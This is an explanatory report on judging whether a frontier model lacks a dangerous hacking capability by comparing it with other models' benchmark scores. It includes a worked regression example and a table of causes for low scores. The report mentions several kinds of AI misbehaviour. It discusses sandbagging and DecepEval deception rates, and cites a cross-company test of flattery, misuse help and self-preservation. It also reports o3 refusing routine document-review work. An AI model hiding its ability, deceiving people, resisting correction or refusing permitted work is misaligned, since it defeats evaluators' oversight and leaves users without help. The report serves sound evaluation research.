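Models with similar scores on the index can perform very differently on a particular task. In an example from September 2026, Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Yet GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from the same company, had opposite results on AISI's Zero Energy network. This can happen whenever a task needs many steps in a row to succeed, because a modest improvement at each step can turn certain failure into regular success.

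The order of models also changes with the field. Astra led the general index, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, by 167 to 164. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for such fields. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI adds that highly specialised models may get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field. A reviewer who relied only on the general index could miss a small model built for biology.

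Kimi K3 had the opposite profile. On the benchmarks that the major companies use, it typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its hacking skills were much weaker, as AISI and CAISI found when they tested the model together for UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results, for which the institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards:

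| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score for building attacks on browser flaws | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company, average steps completed | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, so it has the ability but can't use it reliably. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to popular benchmarks and that this somewhat weakened its general ability. If so, the general scores would exaggerate how similar K3 is to the best closed models. Another possible explanation is how Moonshot trained it.

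### Shared training and distillation

Models related through their training share a lineage. Fable and Mythos are as closely related as possible because they share one underlying model, so a dangerous skill in one is also present in the other. Two models that a company fine-tuned from the same starting point are also closely related, though the fine-tuning may have given one skills that the other lacks. Outsiders can seldom check lineage unless the developers disclose it.

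Models from different companies can also be related through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A student's dangerous skill is evidence about its teacher only if the skill came from the teacher's outputs. The clearest proof would be training data containing working attacks that the teacher wrote, which would show that the teacher can write them, however well the student does. Without such examples, the student's developer could compare versions trained with and without the teacher's outputs. If only the version trained with them has the skill, the outputs probably contributed to it.

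Without such evidence, the skill may have come from somewhere else. The student also learned from its own pre-training data and perhaps from several teachers, and its developer may have added hacking exercises. Even if the teacher's outputs helped, they may have taught only programming and patient problem-solving, which the student then applied to hacking. In that case the teacher has the component skills, but nobody has shown that it can combine them to hack.

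A student can also become more reliable than its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a task once in 50 attempts, and the student's developer collects thousands of the teacher's attempts and trains the student only on the successes. The student might then solve the task half the time. This would refute a claim that the teacher cannot do the task at all, but the student's success rate would overstate the teacher's.

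A student model's weakness is little evidence that its teacher is weak. The student may be smaller, or its developer may have trained it badly. Most importantly, the teacher's safeguards may have blocked the dangerous outputs the student needed to learn from. So the teacher's developer shouldn't cite a weak student as evidence that the teacher lacks a capability.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable by training K3 on its best outputs, and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia GB300 chips. The Decoder connected the alleged distillation with K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a collection of Fable's answers would include a lot of programming and general knowledge but few attacks. A model trained on that collection could match Fable on ordinary benchmarks and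 still be poor at building exploits.

The explanation is plausible, but K3's scores don't show that distillation took place. Open-weight models generally trail further on hacking than on other skills, and benchmark tuning would produce the same pattern. K3 might also have needed more than the 100 million tokens that the institutes allowed on the 32-step attack. The timing also weakens the accusation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to collect Fable's outputs and train on them. That could be enough for a last round of fine-tuning, but hardly for the main training run. A more useful test would be to check whether K3 is also unusually weak in the parts of biology that Anthropic's filters block and strong in the parts they allow.

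If Kratsios is right, K3's success in one attack out of ten would be weak evidence about Fable, because Moonshot could have taught K3 those skills itself. K3's failure to gain full control in any ExploitBench task would also be no evidence that the model underneath Fable can't do so.

### When similarity is an argument for safety

So far the comparison has raised doubts about company A's model, but developers can also use it to argue that a model is probably safe because a similar one turned out to be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act, includes a version of this argument. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission in July 2025, covers the most advanced models.

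The argument begins with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions for the risk in question. The developer must have put it on the market before the chapter came out, or completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's architecture, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

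The developer may then treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it passes the following test:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm, compared with the reference model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on every relevant light-weight benchmark. These must be at least state of the art and measure both general abilities and those specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
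3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

Developers must also allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and what they don't know about the reference model. A model that meets these conditions does not need independent external testing for that risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. METR (2025) includes a section for models that qualify in its template for a company's safety framework.

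The second condition avoids the main weakness of a general index by also requiring the new model to score no higher than the reference model on tests of the dangerous skill. But this comparison cannot detect an error that affects both models. If the developer under-elicited the reference model and then tested the new one with the same weak methods, the new model could pass easily even if both were dangerous.

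A rival's closed model could almost never be a reference model. The Commission assumes that a developer has enough insight into its own models, but into others only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. A reviewer needs much less information to treat a rival's success as a warning. This difference is reasonable because a mistaken warning only leads to some extra testing, which a dangerous model might not get if a reviewer were wrongly reassured.

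If a rival's model shows a dangerous ability and closely resembles a company's reference model, the company may no longer be able to say that there are no reasonable grounds for concern. Once the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to carry out all the assessments it skipped for the models that relied on it.

NIST's draft guidelines also recommend comparing models, but not as a substitute for testing. They define "proxy models" as deployed models, either older or from another company, with capabilities similar to those of the model a company is planning. (A proxy task is a test.) Before development starts, the company studies proxy models to forecast what its own model might be able to do and how people might misuse it. It should record how the proxy models differ from its own and how uncertain that makes the forecast. When the forecast is uncertain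 and the model might need stronger protections, NIST suggests testing it more often. Before deployment, the company still tests its own model and compares the results with what proxy models have done in the real world to judge how informative the tests are.

NIST also recommends looking at less similar models. If a less capable model presents a risk, the company should give priority to testing for that risk. Success by a weaker model is stronger evidence that A's model has a capability than success by an equal one, and success by a much stronger model is weak evidence. Failure by a stronger model is better evidence that A's model lacks the capability than failure by a weaker one, provided that the testers tried hard enough.

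### Choosing comparators before seeing their scores

NIST's definition creates a difficulty for a reviewer, who can't choose models with similar dangerous capabilities when company A's dangerous capabilities are the thing in dispute. The reviewer has to choose by other features, and should do so before looking at how the candidates scored on dangerous tasks:

1. Write down the ability in dispute and the version of A's model that the claim covers, which for an inability claim is the version without safeguards.
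2. Choose a measure of similarity and how close a model must be. A general index is usually the best start, along with a harmless skill close to the dangerous one, such as software engineering for a hacking claim. Leave out any index that includes tests of the dangerous skill itself. Epoch's cyber index, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, would be unsuitable for a hacking claim.
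3. List every model that qualifies, open or closed, including those for which nobody has published a dangerous-capability score. Add a few that are clearly weaker or stronger than A's model.
4. Note the release date and any known lineage of each. Five versions of one underlying model are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.
5. Date the list, store it where the team can't quietly change it, and only then look up the scores.

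It matters whether a team defines "comparable" before or after seeing the scores, because it can choose a definition that gives the answer it wants. Suppose eight models are roughly as capable as the deployed model, and four of them have the dangerous ability. A team that has seen the scores could restrict the list to models of the same size, or released in the same quarter, until only three remain, none of which has the ability. It could then report, truthfully, that no comparable model has it. A critic could use another definition to select three models that all have it. Readers who didn't know how the team and the critic chose their definitions might find both sensible.

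Choosing comparable models fairly is harder after news of a rival's success, because the reviewer already knows at least one score. Company B's model drew attention because it succeeded, while similar models that failed the same task went unnoticed. The reviewer should therefore apply the same rule for what counts as comparable to all of them, and include every model that qualifies, whether or not it succeeded. If only B's model succeeded out of nine that qualify, the probability that A's model has the ability rises far less than if all nine had succeeded. Teams can avoid part of the problem by writing the rule when they first claim that their model lacks the ability, before any rival has a result. If they didn't, they can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the scores to write it.

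## Predicting a model's score from other models' scores

Once a reviewer has a list of comparators, chosen before anyone looked at their scores on the dangerous test, those scores can help estimate what company A's model would probably get. The reviewer plots each comparator's score against its general ability, fits a line through the points, and reads off the value at the general ability of A's model. The reviewer can then compare this prediction with the score A measured and with the pass mark.

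### Why scores on different tests rise together

The method depends on general ability helping to predict the dangerous skill. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the scores of 77 publicly available models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding two more, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

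The likely reason is that developers rarely improve one skill at a time. More computing power or better training data helps a model with almost every kind of text, and different tests draw on the same component skills. Hacking, for example, requires programming and carrying out a long plan. When Ruan and colleagues predicted how well models work as agents on tasks with many steps, a programming test was among the most informative predictors.

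However, the 80% figure overstates how much a reviewer could learn from general ability, because the models ranged from about one billion to 180 billion parameters. Like the correlations between benchmarks, the link is probably weaker among models as similar as those a reviewer would compare.

### From test scores to a single index

Exam boards had a similar problem long before AI companies did, because they need to compare students who sat different papers. Their solution is item response theory, which gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains, the chance of a correct answer depends only on these two numbers:

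P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% as ability increases and falling towards zero as ability decreases.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

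score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that never took the same test still get positions on one scale, as long as other models link their tests.

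Epoch's Capabilities Index uses this approach with continually updated data. The same index value corresponds to very different scores on different tests. GPT-5 mini, with an index value of about 142, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

A reviewer can treat a dangerous-capability test as one more benchmark. The reviewer already knows the comparators' index values, so they only have to estimate the test's difficulty and slope from the comparators' scores on it. They can then put the index of A's model into the formula to predict that model's score. The general index is suitable for predicting hacking scores because, as Epoch AI notes, it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

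CAISI uses a related method to combine hacking tests into one score. On its scale, an increase of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher.

Observational scaling laws, the method that Ruan and colleagues introduced, add the link to training compute. An ordinary scaling law describes how performance grows with compute within one family of models, and researchers usually have to train several sizes of a model to find it. Ruan and colleagues instead used models that already existed, and split the relationship in two:

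S_m ≈ θ_f × log(compute of m) + ν_f

logit(score of m on the new test) ≈ β × S_m + α

S_m is the general ability of model m, calculated from ordinary benchmarks. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. In the upper equation, θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some developers get more ability than others from the same compute. In the lower equation, β and α are the same for every family. A reviewer who can calculate S_m from public benchmarks needs only the lower equation and no estimate of compute.

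### How well such predictions have done

Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. On two suites of agent tasks, they predicted the scores of the best models, including GPT-4, from models that scored more than ten percentage points lower. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that did not exist yet, and the predictions matched the results of 20 later releases well.

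Ho and colleagues measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula explained. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But the formula was fitted to those same scores, so it would probably do worse on a new test. It also made systematic errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A model trained hard on one skill will beat its predicted score there, and hacking could easily be such a skill.

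Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to predict, because most of these tests are new and few models have taken them. According to Ho and colleagues, few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve and the formula probably overestimates the test's difficulty. The predicted score for A's model would then be too low, which is a more dangerous error for a safety team than a prediction that is too high.

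Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared several predictors by fitting them to earlier models and testing them on later ones. They used six ordinary benchmarks and found these typical errors:

| Predictor | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A combined score from other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Rating from people's preferences between answers | 8.0 |
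| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

This supports choosing comparison models by a general index rather than by compute or release date. But even the best predictor was typically off by about seven points. The predictions were also based on 38 models and covered tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Pimpale and colleagues also made a forecast for Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. In February 2025 they predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 55% of the challenges with little elicitation and 66% with more. CAISI later found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 73.5%. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast was evidently somewhat low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be, because they did not account for models that do more computation while answering.

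Their programming results show that scores also depend on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. If some comparators had expert elicitation and others had hardly any, the fitted line would partly reflect how hard the testers worked. A reviewer should use scores from one tester with one set-up where possible. The prediction then estimates what A's model would score with that level of effort.

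General ability is a much worse guide to what a model tends to do than to what it can do. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between general capability and the propensity for unsafe behaviour. In *DecepEval* (2026), GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored similarly on long tasks but deceived at very different rates when the tests encouraged deception. A reviewer can use a general capability index to question a claim that a model is unable to do something, but the index has little bearing on an argument that the model is trustworthy.

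### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose company A's model has a general index of 155 and scored 38 on a hacking test with a pass mark of 60. Company A claims that the model cannot carry out the attack in question. Seven comparison models took the same test with the same set-up. All numbers here are invented.

| Comparator's index | Score | Score on the fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
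| 140 | 18 | 22.2 | −4.2 |
| 143 | 33 | 27.4 | +5.6 |
| 146 | 27 | 32.6 | −5.6 |
| 149 | 46 | 37.9 | +8.1 |
| 152 | 36 | 43.1 | −7.1 |
| 155 | 58 | 48.3 | +9.7 |
| 158 | 47 | 53.5 | −6.5 |

The scores lie in the middle of the range, where the S-curve is nearly straight, so a straight line fits well enough. For scores near 0 or 100, the reviewer should fit the S-curve instead.

1. **Slope.** The average index is 149 and the average score is 37.9. For each comparator, multiply its distance from the average index by its score, then add up the results to get 438. Add up the squared distances to get 252. The slope is 438 / 252 = 1.74, so each extra index point goes with 1.74 more points on the hacking test.
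2. **Prediction.** A's model is six points above the average index, so its predicted score is 37.9 + 6 × 1.74 = 48.3.
3. **Residual spread.** Square the differences in the last column and add them up to get 333.6. Divide by 5, which is the number of comparators minus the two quantities already estimated (the line's height and slope), and take the square root. The result is 8.2 points, the typical distance of a comparator from the line.
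4. **Standard error of the prediction.** This is 8.2 × √(1 + 1/7 + 6²/252) = 9.3. The 1 allows for the scatter of individual models, 1/7 for uncertainty about the line's height, and 6²/252 for uncertainty about its slope, which grows with distance from the average index.
5. **Chance of passing.** The pass mark is 11.7 points above the prediction, or 1.26 standard errors. With so few comparators, the reviewer should use the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which allows for the spread itself being uncertain. It gives about a 13% chance of a true score of 60 or more. The normal distribution would give 10%.

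The predicted score is 48, with a 95% prediction interval from 24 to 72, nearly half the scale. A scored 38, about ten points below the prediction. Roughly one model in six with this index would score 38 or lower, so a gap of this size doesn't suggest that anything went wrong in A's test.

The 13% doesn't account for A's own test, which A failed. If that test misses the ability 30% of the time when a model has it, the probability falls to about 4%.

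Now a rival's model scores 67 on the same test. How much this changes depends on the rival's general index:

| | Seven comparators | With a rival at index 161 | With a rival at index 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score for A's model | 48.3 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Residual spread | 8.2 | 7.9 | 13.4 |
| Standard error of the prediction | 9.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Chance of a true score of 60 or more | 13% | 15% | 31% |
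| The same after A's failed test | 4% | 5% | 12% |

The press would report the same score and the same crossing of the pass mark in both cases. But the original line predicted about 59 for a model at index 161, and about a quarter of such models would score 67 or more, so that rival is doing roughly what stronger models do. At index 149, the line predicted 38, and only about one model in a hundred would reach 67. A crossing should therefore worry A when the score is surprisingly high for a model of the rival's general ability.

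The surprising result raises the chance for A's model because it moves the line up, though by less than four points, and widens the spread of the comparators around it by more than half. The wider spread also makes very low scores more likely, and the 95% interval now runs from 15 to 89. The chance is 31% partly because general ability has turned out to be a poor predictor of this skill.

The reviewer should find out why the rival did so well before relying on that number. If its test contained one of the errors that inflate scores, the reviewer should remove the point from the fit. If the rival used a new scaffold, the comparators would probably have scored higher with it too, and A can rerun its own test with that scaffold. The unexpectedly high score mainly reflects the rival itself only if its developer trained it specially for hacking.

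### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model on 7 April. About three weeks later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three.

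A reviewer who took the Mythos result as a warning about OpenAI's next model would have been right. If OpenAI had claimed in mid-April that GPT-5.5 couldn't complete such an attack, perhaps because no earlier model had, the claim would have been false. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed this range.

The inference worked less well for other hacking skills. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. With ten runs each, chance would often produce such a gap. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network at the time, in three of ten runs, and Epoch AI notes that every other model had failed all ten. If GPT-5.5 also had a 30% success rate, it would fail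 ten times in a row less than 3% of the time, but its rate could still be 5% or 10%.

Epoch AI combined the available hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend for leading models, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had considered the two models equal, partly because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because the commentators relied on tests where both models scored too close to the maximum to show how far apart they were. For instance, among AISI's shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time.

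No one could have run the formal calculation in April, because Epoch's index requires at least four general benchmark results. The early version of Mythos Preview still has a hacking index but no general one. The same problem can arise with any restricted model, since outsiders can't benchmark it. A reviewer then has to rely on rougher signs of similarity, such as the model's release date and the scores its developer chooses to publish.

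### When similar general scores misled

In late 2025, CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking alongside six others. On knowledge tests, K2 Thinking was close to GPT-5, and on hacking tests it was well behind:

| Test (% solved) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| GPQA, advanced science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 |
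| SWE-Bench Verified, programming | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |

A reviewer who chose GPT-5 as the comparator because of its knowledge scores would have expected K2 Thinking to solve far more of Cybench than it did. Rankings also differed between the two hacking tests, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss beating K2 Thinking on Cybench and losing to it on CVE-Bench. A prediction therefore applies to one test, and the reviewer still has to argue that the test represents the real-world ability in the claim.

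Across all seven models in the full table, which includes three DeepSeek models, SWE-Bench Verified has a correlation of about 0.74 with Cybench and 0.88 with CVE-Bench, compared with about 0.56 and 0.58 for GPQA. Seven models are too few to be sure of the difference, but it makes sense that a programming test predicts hacking better than a science test does. A reviewer judging a hacking claim could predict the score from a general index and again from a software engineering index, and treat a large disagreement as a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

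Predictions based on general scores would also have been far off for Kimi K3, which scored about 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading American models. The benchmark awards points for 16 stages of an attack, so K3 completed about five on average and the leading models about 12.

K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions was below about 7%. This is hard to infer from its average score of 32%. If a claim of inability concerns full control, the reviewer should fit the comparators' rates of gaining full control and use the average score only as supporting evidence.

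UK AISI and CAISI also warn that their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is less certain than those for other models, because it is based only on ExploitBench. K3 may be relatively better at other kinds of hacking. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it isn't weak at everything.

These cases show that a model can score 30 or 40 points below its general peers, so a rival's success is a reason to retest A's model but not a measurement of it. K2 Thinking and K3 both fell short of their peers, but a model that its developer trained for hacking could score as far above its peers.

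### Few comparators, and fewer families

Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same accuracy as all 47, while 12 chosen at random did worse. They recommend testing 10 to 20. The best sets covered a wide range of ability, which allows a more precise estimate of the line's slope. Few dangerous-capability tests have public results for even ten models under the same conditions. With seven models, it would be a mistake to fit separate effects for reasoning and programming, as Ruan and colleagues did, because an equation with that many parameters would fit noise in the sample.

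Models from the same family reduce the effective sample size further because they share training data and methods. If one is unusually good at hacking, the others probably are too. *DecepEval* also found a resemblance in behaviour, with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 having similar rates of deception despite different capability scores.

In the invented example, suppose that the three comparators above the line, at index 143, 149 and 155, all come from company B and the four below it from company C. For a model with an index of 155, a line through B's models alone predicts 58, and a line through C's predicts 42. The original prediction of 48 describes neither family. If A's training methods resemble B's, its model is close to the pass mark and the shortfall is 20 points. If they resemble C's, the shortfall is only four points and needs little explanation.

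A reviewer can detect this by marking each comparator's family on the plot and looking for families whose points stay on one side of the line. A statistician would fit a model with a separate effect for each family, but two or three families are too few to estimate how much families differ. Reporting both predictions is more honest.

The index values are uncertain too. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a similar index to track what AI services cost and found that its errors varied widely between models. It pulled the least certain estimates towards the average of models released at the same time. If the index of A's model could be wrong by about three points either way, the chance of a true score of 60 or more rises from 13% to about 16%. Errors in the comparators' index values tend to flatten the line, which lowers the prediction for a model near the top of the range.

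### Long tasks

A straight line or gentle curve assumes that scores rise gradually, but on long tasks they may not, as the Zero Energy results showed. If an attack has 32 steps, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 98% it is 52%. The weaker models on a reviewer's plot would all score about zero, and a line through them would predict zero for A's model even when it was close to succeeding regularly.

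Fitting the average number of steps completed helps because it changes more smoothly than the rate of complete attacks. But steps differ in difficulty. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The next model can get past an obstacle like this even if it stopped every comparison model.

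Ruan and colleagues offer some evidence against abrupt jumps in ability. They studied four abilities that earlier researchers had described as appearing suddenly as models grew, and found that each followed a smooth curve once they plotted enough models. They could often predict where the curve would rise using only models that scored slightly better than chance. However, the tasks were short, such as subtracting three-digit numbers and unscrambling words, so the finding may not apply to an attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours.

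Predictions have been less reliable for long hacking tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded that trend, so a prediction fitted to the models available in March would have been too low for both. A newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, then doubled the original's success rate on The Last Ones. A developer that keeps training its model after making a claim therefore can't assume that an old prediction still applies.

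### General scores that are themselves inflated

Developers can train models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that its index overestimates some models for this reason, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of this difference may arise because people often run the private tests on Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse.

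If the index for A's model is inflated, the model's predicted hacking score will be too high, and A may waste time looking for an ability the model doesn't have. If a comparator's index is inflated and the comparator does badly on the hacking test, as Kimi K3 did, it pulls down the upper end of the line and makes A's model look safer than it is.

An inflated index is most misleading when it belongs to the rival that crossed the pass mark. Suppose that rival's published index is 161, but would be 149 on benchmarks its developer had never trained on. Given the published index, its score of 67 is about what we would expect, and the chance that A's model passes is 15%. Given the corrected index, the score is far higher than expected, and the chance is 31%. So before dismissing an open-weight model's success as what its general ability would predict, a reviewer should check that ability on private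 or newly written benchmarks.

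## Finding out why a model scores lower than its peers

In the worked example, company A's model scored 38 on the hacking test. The score predicted from its comparators was 48, or 52 with a surprisingly strong rival included. The shortfall, the gap between the predicted score and the measured one, is 10 or 14 points. Gaps of that size are common when a prediction is this rough. A still needs to know what caused this one, because the low score supports A's claim if the model can't carry out the attack, but not if it declined many of the tasks.

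There are five likely causes, and they leave different traces:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The score moves towards the prediction on a new run or new tasks | Repeat the test with more tasks and attempts |
| Refusals | The transcripts contain tasks the model declined | Test a version without refusals |
| Under-elicitation | The score rises with better tools, more tokens or better prompts | Run the rival's set-up on A's model |
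| Sandbagging | The score jumps after training on a handful of correct solutions, and better tools may make no difference | Fine-tune on the task |
| Real lack of the capability | Nothing above moves the score much, and fine-tuning raises it slowly | Fine-tune on the task and plot the score against the amount of training |

A lower score supports the claim that a model can't do the tasks only if it comes from a real lack of capability. A low score can also have several causes at once. A model might decline some tasks, run out of tokens on others and be unable to do the rest. It makes sense to start with the easier tests, since reading transcripts takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning a large model.

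### Chance and refusals

Suppose A's test has 100 tasks and the model tried each once. A model that solves 60% of such tasks on average would score 38 or lower in less than one run in 100,000, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain why a model that should pass scored 38. Many hacking suites are much smaller. With 20 tasks, the same model would solve eight or fewer about 6% of the time, so a reviewer couldn't dismiss luck so easily.

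Repeating the run shows how much the score varies between runs, and testing the model on new tasks of the same kind shows whether the original tasks happened to suit it badly. A gap may remain after both checks, because models ordinarily scatter around the fitted line and A's model may simply be worse at hacking than its peers.

Refusals are easy to count, and the count limits how much they can have lowered a model's score. If A's model declined 15 of the 100 tasks and solved 38 of the other 85, it could have scored at most 53 without refusals. If it would have solved the declined tasks at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored about 45. The limit doesn't help when a model declines nearly everything. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of questions about planning biological attacks because it always refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight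 LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to comply and to do well at biology, and it then beat the expert baseline.

To keep refusals from lowering the score, reviewers should test a version of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse, with any external filters switched off. But a model can also respond to a dangerous task with a vague plan or a half-finished exploit, which a grader will record as a genuine failure. Training against refusals may not change this behavior, so reviewers should read a sample of the failures as well as count the refusals.

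### Running the rival's set-up, or letting the rival run the test

If company B has published the scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts behind its result, company A can copy them and rerun the test on its own model. This is the most direct check for under-elicitation.

Suppose the new set-up raises A's model from 38 to 50. The model is then ten points below the pass mark of 60, which weakens the inability claim. But the comparators were tested on the old set-up and might also have gained about 12 points from the new one. If so, the shortfall is as large as before and still needs an explanation. A can find out by rerunning at least the open-weight comparators on the new set-up.

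A copied set-up can fail because B left out a detail, or because B spent months fitting it to its own model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) saw something similar on a small scale in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, when they tried many prompts on a group of models. Different models improved with different prompts, and apparently unrelated text sometimes raised a score. So if B's prompts don't help A's model, other prompts may. A gain of a few points from a new prompt is also weak evidence that the model was hiding ability.

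B's engineers could avoid some of these problems by testing A's model themselves. The nearest precedent is from June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, using only public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) published its results on the same day, 27 August.

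Anthropic mostly measured the models' tendencies, such as flattering users, helping with misuse or trying to preserve themselves. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests more readily than it had expected. These results show almost nothing about whether a model can break into a network. The exercise is a precedent for competitors giving each other access and publishing what they find, but not for one developer overturning another's claim that its model can't do something.

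Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models also ran into practical obstacles that would matter more in a capability test. Both companies relaxed some external filters for each other, but they worked through the public API. Anthropic couldn't include o3-pro, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools didn't work with the API that model needed. It also couldn't use any test that relied on a model's private reasoning. Partly because it knew its own models better, Anthropic decided not to make precise numerical comparisons. In a capability test, such unfamiliarity could make the other company's claim that its model lacks a capability look better supported than it is.

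When Anthropic's automated auditor had o3 play a security engineer's assistant in a simulated company, the model repeatedly refused routine jobs such as reviewing a document. It had refused only 0.7% of the time in OpenAI's own hacking tests. A low refusal rate in one set-up doesn't guarantee a low rate in another, so A should count refusals in the same run that produced the score.

### Fine-tuning on the task

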